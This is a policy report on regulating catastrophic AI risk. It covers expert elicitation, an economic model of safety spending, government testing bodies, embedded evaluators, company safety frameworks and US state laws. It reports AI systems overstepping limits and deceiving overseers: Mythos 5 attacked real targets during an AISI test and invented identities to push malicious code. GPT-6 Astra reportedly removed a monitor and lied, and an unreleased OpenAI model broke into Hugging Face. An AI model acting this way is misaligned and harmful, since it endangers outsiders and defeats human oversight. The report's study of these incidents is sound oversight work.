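Regulators in other fields have long had to use expert opinion where data are scarce. Structured elicitation collects those opinions in a way that reduces some known biases. The organisers first define the event precisely, for instance "human extinction caused mainly by an AI system before 2050", and break it into steps, such as a system acquiring dangerous abilities, escaping and then resisting shutdown. Each expert privately gives a probability and a range for each step, so that nobody copies the most senior person. The experts then see one another's reasons and revise their figures. In some versions, the organisers also set test questions with known answers and give more weight to experts who do well on them.

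Structured expert elicitation would improve on casual p(doom) figures, mainly because it shows which step people disagree about. But test questions are a weaker guide to experts' reliability here than in other fields. Even if an expert predicts next year's benchmark scores accurately, nobody can check whether that skill carries over to predicting extinction. An organiser who invited mostly safety researchers would also get a different answer from one who invited engineers in industry.

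Even the final averaging involves a choice of method. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. Their ordinary average is about 3.4%, because the highest figure accounts for almost all of the total. Their geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 0.1%. The same three opinions therefore imply about 270 million expected deaths or 8 million, depending on the method. A panel should publish the whole spread so that whoever has to decide can see it.

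### How much safety is worth buying?

Jones, a Stanford economist, asks whether a government can act sensibly without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is. He takes the development of AI as given and works out how much to spend on making it safer. As a rough comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In the model, a representative person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. An extinction risk δ(x), which falls as x rises, comes due once, after about ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

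u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the life still to come, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best choice, a little more safety is worth exactly as much as the consumption it costs. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, that condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life).

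Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values, which make the right-hand side 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. So even pessimistic assumptions about effectiveness justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

In the fuller model, the baseline risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. It drops to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. On average the best level was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

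Optimal spending in the model is zero despite 8 million expected deaths because, at that level of risk, the first dollars buy too little safety to justify the consumption they displace. How much safety a dollar buys is a guess. The average of 8.1% also depends on Jones's assumption that the risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 2%; with a range up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. A government using the model therefore still has to judge the disputed probability. But the model does show that anyone who accepts a risk of around 1%, and thinks money can reduce it at all efficiently, should want far more safety work than a token budget would pay for.

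This argument is about spending, not about whether to release a model. Jones's earlier work gives less support for precaution in release decisions, since it found that fairly large extinction risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer.

### Should existential risk guide regulation?

Those who prioritize existential risk can argue that, even if it is unlikely, it is the one harm after which no government can correct its mistake. Many also appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, an argument known as longtermism. Jones's calculation counts only people now alive, which shows that the case for priority does not depend on longtermism. Another argument concerns timing. Amodei recommended starting with transparency laws and adding stricter rules as evidence accumulated. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that, since Amodei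 expected powerful AI within one or two years, the evidence could come too late for legislatures to use.

Critics have disputed this position since the 2023 pause letter. *Future Shock* recounts that Timnit Gebru and three other researchers replied within days that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from existing harms, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, has since developed the philosophical side of the objection. It accepts that long-term risks matter but objects to a method in which even a 1% chance, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, outweighs any present injustice. On this view, the probability comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, yet the formula treats it like the frequency of heads in coin tosses. The formula also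 leaves out rights. If people have rights that others may not violate for the sake of a larger total benefit, then calculating that total cannot justify violating them.

AlgorithmWatch also describes a route to catastrophe that such calculations tend to miss, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, leaving society unable to coordinate a response to existential threats.

The objection about infinite future people does not apply to Jones, who leaves them out, but the jump from 15.8% of GDP to nothing shows that the objection about false precision does. The point about rights may strengthen the case for strict rules, because people who never consented to a risk of death have a complaint whatever the benefits. AlgorithmWatch is least convincing when it suggests that a focus on extinction conveniently costs companies nothing. That may have been true when the subject was mostly research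 grants, but the FRONTIER Act is about catastrophic risk, and its audits and fines would be expensive.

A third position rejects the choice between superintelligence and the present. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Even if AI finds new drugs, for instance, clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform existing institutions, unlike some who accept this argument and defend those institutions as they are. They would ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. On risk, they favour a broad portfolio of defences, of which making the models themselves behave safely is only one part. They think the most neglected part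 is resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover.

They hold this view partly because they expect highly capable models to be widely available, whatever any one company does. If so, a rule that binds only a few leading developers will not be enough, and hospitals and power grids will need to withstand attacks by models that nobody has vetted. An earlier essay from the same circle, AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. It warns that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse, for example by deepening inequality, if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

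The problem with this position is that people can recover only from a disaster that leaves survivors and working institutions. Resilience might keep a cyberattack or an epidemic from growing into an existential catastrophe, and that is a strong reason to fund it. But resilience would offer little against an AI system that has already defeated every attempt to stop it. Mengesha also wants far more preparation for failure, but still holds that prevention dominates the expected-value calculation for existential risk.

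In practice the three camps could support many of the same measures, including incident reporting and better security. They disagree about more burdensome measures, such as blocking a useful model because of a disputed estimate of its risk. A regulator that gave existential risk absolute priority would block too much, since almost any model could conceivably lead to disaster, but ignoring the risk until the evidence was firm could mean acting too late. It is more defensible to require less evidence when the potential harm is more severe and irreversible, and more evidence when the measure is more burdensome.

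### Who should set the level?

The leading companies now largely set the acceptable level of risk themselves, and the FRONTIER Act would leave much of that in place. Under the bill, which is in the U.S. House of Representatives, each large developer would set its own thresholds and decide whether to deploy each model or use it internally. Companies know their models best, but they also earn the revenue from a release, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe own no part of them. Jones concludes that, for this reason, the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly argues in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to laboratories with a strong incentive to release risky systems.

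Companies can also influence the level of acceptable risk by helping to write the law. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, citing Politico, describes a draft that would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures. These thresholds specify how severe the harm must be but not how probable, which is harder to decide for extinction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that the EU AI Act's reliance on industry standards and codes gives developers wide discretion that could weaken the limits on AI agents.

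Expert panels have less money at stake than AI companies. They can judge which risk estimates are defensible and notice when a company has picked one because it suits its interests. Under the FRONTIER Act, panels would only advise on issuing and revoking verifiers' licences. Giving them the final decision would be a mistake, because knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone a mandate to decide what risks other people must bear.

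A regulator can combine technical staff with public accountability. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom argues already provides one public standard for everybody, provides only common wording. Two verifiers could read the same test results, assume probabilities a hundred times apart, and reach opposite verdicts. The developer chooses which licensed verifier to hire, as the newsletter Policy Gradients notes.

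A shared level of acceptable risk would also help companies cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players had to pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players did not know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Companies that each guess at the others' limits are in a similar position. With a published limit, they would still not know where the real danger begins, but they would at least know what their competitors had to do.

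Legislatures have the best claim to make the value judgement, but they are the slowest and least technical of the candidates. They do not need to choose every number. When credible estimates of the risk run from 0.001% to 10%, somebody has to decide which end of the range to act on, and legislators can debate that without understanding how a model works. They could specify whose benefits count, instruct the regulator to use the cautious end for irreversible harms, and require it to publish reasons for each decision. Experts would supply the range, and the regulator would turn the legislature's instructions into limits and update those limits. Some people would involve the public more directly, for example through citizens' assemblies.

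### What ethicists add

Ethicists are useful here mainly because they identify the value judgements in choices that look technical. In Jones's model, the weight on future generations is one of many numbers, but changing it from zero to the equivalent of one generation the size of today's population raises the optimal level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Economists cannot find the correct weight in the data. Ethicists can help by setting out the arguments for each value and pointing out that someone who opposes leaving nuclear waste to future people has trouble defending a weight of zero.

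Ethicists can also test whether a rule is fair. The FRONTIER Act's test allows a gain for one group to offset a danger to another, whether or not those in danger consented. Ethicists could press officials to explain why they tolerate a far higher risk from an AI model than from an airliner. Officials may have a good answer, perhaps that the model will save more lives, but they should have to give it.

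Ethicists can argue about how much risk is acceptable, but even when they agree, they have no more right than engineers to choose a risk on behalf of everyone else. The ethicists on the European Commission's expert group on AI, for example, could argue for forbidding certain uses but could not impose a ban. Ethicists also disagree about whether consequences can ever justify overriding rights and whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, so a government can usually find one who supports what it already wanted to do.

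## How can a government get the technical knowledge that AI companies hold?

Before officials can hold a company to any limit on risk, they have to learn what it knows about what a model can do, how the model behaves when it works alone, whether its safeguards work, how the company uses it internally, and how well it is protected against theft. Answering these questions requires different kinds of access.

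| What the regulator must know | What its staff need to see |
|---|---|
| Capabilities: could the model help someone build a weapon or break into a network? | The model before release, with its filters and refusals switched off |
| Behaviour: does it deceive people or exceed its instructions? | Many long runs, with the model's written reasoning and some of its internal activity |
| Safeguards: can a determined user get round them? | The model as customers will get it, and the design of its filters and monitors |
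| Internal use: what do unreleased models do inside the company? | Activity logs, incident reports, training records and conversations with staff |
| Security: could somebody steal the weights? | Security plans, access records and the premises themselves |

A government can learn very little from testing the commercial product, because filters hide the model's full abilities, usage limits rule out enough trials, and testing can begin only once the model is on sale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts the better options by how much of the model a tester can examine. With black-box access, the tester can only give the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including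 the ability to retrain the model and see how dangerous it becomes.

Testers also need documents and time. Charnock and colleagues would accept black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, but suggest white-box access and comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Testers need time because dangerous behaviour can be rare. If a model does something harmful in 1% of runs, a tester who does 100 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 300 runs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

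Companies have real reasons to limit access. A tester who can retrain a model learns how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several companies may carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file would address most of these risks. They are probably right, though attackers also target testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to some public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

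### Three government bodies

AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the European Commission's AI Office all have a role in evaluating models, but only the AI Office is backed by a law that requires companies to cooperate.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Research organisation inside a government department | Created by the executive, without authorisation from Congress | The AI Act |
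| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand documents and access |
| Power over a model | None; it publishes and advises | None of its own; it tests and issues voluntary guidance | Can demand fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and propose fines |

AISI has money and skill, but Britain has no leading AI developer. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

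AISI had regained at least some access by October. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode is worrying for any institute that depends on goodwill, because AISI had done nothing to forfeit its access.

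CAISI is closer to the companies but weaker as an institution. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never authorised it, so a Commerce Secretary could easily reorganise it. Howard Lutnick did so in 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" in the same agency, which is apparently the same body, so CAISI may have been renamed again.

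In October 2026 that center and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Lawmakers could use this wording in the FRONTIER Act, which does not define "loss of control".

The EU's powers are much stronger on paper. According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the AI Office can request information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, ask for safety measures, and have a model removed from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to back these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.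 Europe therefore has the strongest legal powers over these models, although most of them come from another continent.

### How the Scientific Panel raises an alert

The AI Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office and help it develop evaluation methods. Under Article 90, the Panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

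The alert must identify a contact point at the developer and give the facts and the Panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and may use its powers to investigate. It might start by asking the developer for documents. If those were not enough, it could evaluate the model, with access to the source code where necessary. If the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce that risk.

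The Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to. Still, an alert lets scientists outside the political hierarchy give officials a written warning, which would be awkward to have ignored if an accident followed. The Panel's limited access to information is the greater weakness. Its members can experiment with a released model, and they can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but they first need some reason to ask. They would have had no reason to ask about the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face until the news came out.

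### AISI's test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong, is the best evidence of what government testers can achieve. It describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute had switched off the developers' filters and left internet access open. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

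AISI then investigated why the model had done this by putting it in simulated copies of the test, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even when, asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. A company studying only its own product could hardly have made that comparison, and would have had less reason to publish it. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. That may be true of its newer monitors, but Anthropic had found its own intrusions only by searching old records.

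AISI made mistakes that a regulator would criticise in a company. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but nobody noticed until July 28, when general network monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was not monitoring the test itself. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve by legitimate means. The institute also admits that it was too slow to revisit its policy on internet access as models improved. It ended every run within an hour of discovering the actions.

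Despite its expertise, AISI had the same kind of failure as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a government that tests dangerous models also needs outside scrutiny. AISI disclosed the incident voluntarily and planned an independent review by METR. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties would cover developers but not government testers, which seems a mistake.

AISI avoided this problem in its next major test, held before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, by having other AI models simulate the whole hacking scenario so that no action could reach the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Simulation makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that the scenario is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless recommend treating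 attacks in simulations as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had mistaken real targets for simulated ones.

OpenAI alone decided to release the model anyway. It may have had good reasons, since AISI had tested the model with the filters off.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Even excellent tests of finished models miss some of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise during internal use, long before release, when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor. Safety also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face break-in, by a model that OpenAI never meant to release, supports it.

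In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. The evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. On November 30, Amodei included the idea in an outline for legislation, according to Common Dreams.

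Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a trial in which METR staff had started work at the company with employee-like access. The six staff have company computers, office space and many internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

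OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company.

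Redaction could become the main weakness of the arrangement. Between August and October 2026, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A German version of its report appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch, an unreliable site, so the details may be inaccurate. According to that version, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal.

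A regulator could solve part of this problem by receiving the full text of evaluators' reports, since the government now learns only as much from their findings as the public does. The FRONTIER Act already takes this approach to safety frameworks and model reports, which companies could redact for the public but not for the government. Extending it to evaluators' reports would let officials check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

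### What resident inspectors have achieved

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly bases inspectors at power plants, and reassigns them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. In both industries the inspectors work for the state, and the company cannot remove them. METR's team is small and has no such legal protection. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

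What resident inspectors prevent is hard to measure because regulators put them in all the riskiest places, leaving no similar places without inspectors for comparison. Banking provides some indirect evidence. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared similar American banks and found that those receiving more attention from supervisors held less risky loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. However, their result concerns how much attention the banks received, not whether the supervisors worked on site.

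Regulators with access to a company can still look in the wrong place or fail to act promptly on what they find. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, federal inspectors were based on site, but leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid by the time workers discovered the hole in 2002. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not force the bank to fix them fast enough.

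Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators of AI will achieve little if their findings don't affect a company's decisions. Alek Westover and Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, warn of the opposite danger, that case-by-case checks could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This risk is greatest where evaluators can certify but not object, which is a reason to pair them with a regulator that can act.

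### Can a government afford the expertise?

One objection is that governments cannot hire or equip enough people to do this work. Ordinary US federal pay stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Government budgets have been small. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions in passing $10 million for CAISI, while METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Business Standard calls AISI the world's best-funded government AI body but gives no amount.

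The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse. It creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and has the Commerce Secretary fill it. It authorises no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only limited fees. Yet the office would have to meet the 180-day deadline for its regulations, then license verifiers, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The June draft had given many of these tasks to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and authority to pay technical experts above the normal scale.

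A legal duty to test AI models can have no effect if the government lacks the staff to do the testing. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and if it was too busy to finish testing by its deadline, the company could release the model just as if the tests had found no problems. Deadlines are reasonable, since companies should not have to wait forever, but missing one should trigger an extension or a public explanation.

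The objection is much weaker against government testing in general than against the bill as written. The United States has only about five frontier companies, and Khan suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Suppose the regulator placed 10 evaluators in each company and employed another 50 centrally. At $500,000 each, including overheads, those 100 people would cost $50 million a year. The June draft's $100 million would cover them and leave half for computing and other expenses. For comparison, a company that only just met the bill's $10 billion spending test would spend over $3 billion a year on AI development.

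Funding alone would not give the government everything it needs. It already has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, but Khan points out that it lacks the clearances and data-sharing arrangements to use them easily for testing models. It could require companies to supply computing power, which OpenAI provides to Apollo. The company would then control the machines, so officials would need to keep some tests secret and run them elsewhere. Staff hired from the companies might also be lenient with them if they hope to return. Competitive pay, cooling-off periods and a ban on holding shares would help, but they would not remove personal ties to former colleagues.

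In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, include government capacity among the measures they consider worthwhile even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. That seems right for hiring evaluators, because a government that knows what models can do will make better decisions about defence and hospitals whether or not AI poses an extinction risk.

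### Turning test results into decisions

Even an accurate technical report can leave an official unsure what to do. Suppose evaluators run a new model 100 times in simulation and it attacks an outsider twice. The measured rate is 2%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%. The evaluators should state that range and explain whether a flaw in the test could have caused the attacks and how far the result applies outside the test. Paskov and colleagues call these last two questions internal and external validity.

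Lawyers have to establish which legal powers the finding allows officials to use. In the EU they would ask whether two simulated attacks amount to a "serious and substantiated concern", and what further evidence would satisfy a court. They might advise that the result justifies demanding the company's internal logs but not yet withdrawing the model. They would also make sure the company could see the case against it and reply, and that officials recorded why they chose one measure over another.

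An ethicist asks whether it would be worse to act on a rate of 7% when the true rate is 0.2%, or the other way round. If the legislature has told the regulator to be cautious about irreversible harm, the ethicist can help apply that instruction, for example by asking whether an attack would shut down a website for an afternoon or make a hospital's records permanently inaccessible.

The three kinds of staff should do much of this work before the test. They could agree that the release can proceed if there are no attacks in 300 runs, that one or two attacks would require more runs, and that three or more would send the decision to the head of the regulator. The company could then plan for a delay, and would find it harder to argue afterwards that a bad result did not count. The agreement would also make it harder for officials to dismiss a bad result if a minister wanted the model released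 quickly.

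## What can companies' own rules and voluntary agreements achieve?

The leading AI companies already publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a test goes badly. They began doing so before any law required it, and most frontier AI laws now build on these frameworks.

### How a safety framework works

For each dangerous capability, a safety framework specifies a threshold, the tests for whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the company must then have in place. Companies use different terms. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical risk, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels.

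Suppose a company sets its threshold at the point where a model gives novices substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the company runs a trial with a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty. Half the novices can use the model and half can use only the internet. The internet group gets 20% of the steps right and the model group gets 45%. If the company decided beforehand that "substantial" means doubling the success rate, the model has crossed the threshold. The company must then add filters for dangerous questions and protect the model's weights better before release, or hold the model back. A careful company also sets a warning line below the threshold, because the model may improve between tests.

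The company makes every judgement in this process. If it had defined "substantial" as tripling the success rate, the same model would have passed. Mengesha also points out that the frameworks treat each hazard separately and have no planned response to some cases, such as a model that copies itself outside the company but fails to improve itself further. This is a serious omission for existential risk, since nobody would know whether such a model could still be contained.

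### The case for self-regulation

Companies know more about their models than anyone else and can act on that knowledge within days. The National Law Review adds that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, whereas a company can change its safeguards as its models change.

AI companies have voluntarily restricted or paused work on their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, after the Hugging Face break-in. In late November the leaders of both companies cited their own recent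 pauses in testing and releasing models that had fallen short of safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). By comparison, a new regulator under the FRONTIER Act could take months just to write its first rules.

Companies can act quickly, which is a good reason to let them act first but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. A company that can pause within days can resume just as quickly, and its competitors' progress gives it a reason to do so.

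### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No developer outside the United States signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

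The accord commits each company to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes in full:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
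- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company acts on them

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
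| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These are modest steps. A company meets the auditor deadline once it hires an auditor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditor could start a month before any minimum standards exist. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

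Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency, and companies need not publish the audits. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. It has a little legal force because US law forbids companies to deceive the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case against a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor, but a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not be deceiving the public.

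The accord may matter most as a model for legislation in Congress. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and companies that have publicly called these checks critical to a safe future will find it harder to argue that a law requiring the checks would be ruinous.

### Government access before release

Companies also let the US government test some models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI, the US testing body, since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the companies supply versions with reduced safeguards and that the new agreements allow testing in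 classified settings.

The release of Mythos led the White House to consider going further. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of a process in which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June created a voluntary 30-day review window for models with strong hacking skills but gave the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Thirty days would still be a large improvement for testers, who have sometimes had less than a week.

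Outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official told reporters on August 3 that the detailed framework was final but did not describe its contents. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

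The government's other dealings with these companies also make it unclear how voluntary the tests are. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons. In June, CSIS reports, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A company that declines a voluntary test knows that officials have other ways to hurt it. That threat may keep companies cooperating, but how it is used depends on who is in office and what they want, which need not be safety.

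### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

California and New York have turned part of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though companies may redact sensitive details. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules.

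| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Developers with the full duties | Over 10^26 operations for a model and at least $500 million in revenue the previous year | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
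| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In May 2026, CSIS could identify only three models above the computation threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI. The real number is almost certainly higher, since companies seldom disclose how much computation they use.

SB 53 and RAISE are both weaker than earlier proposals that failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators considered requiring outside evaluation in both SB 53 and RAISE but removed it, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits starting in 2028.

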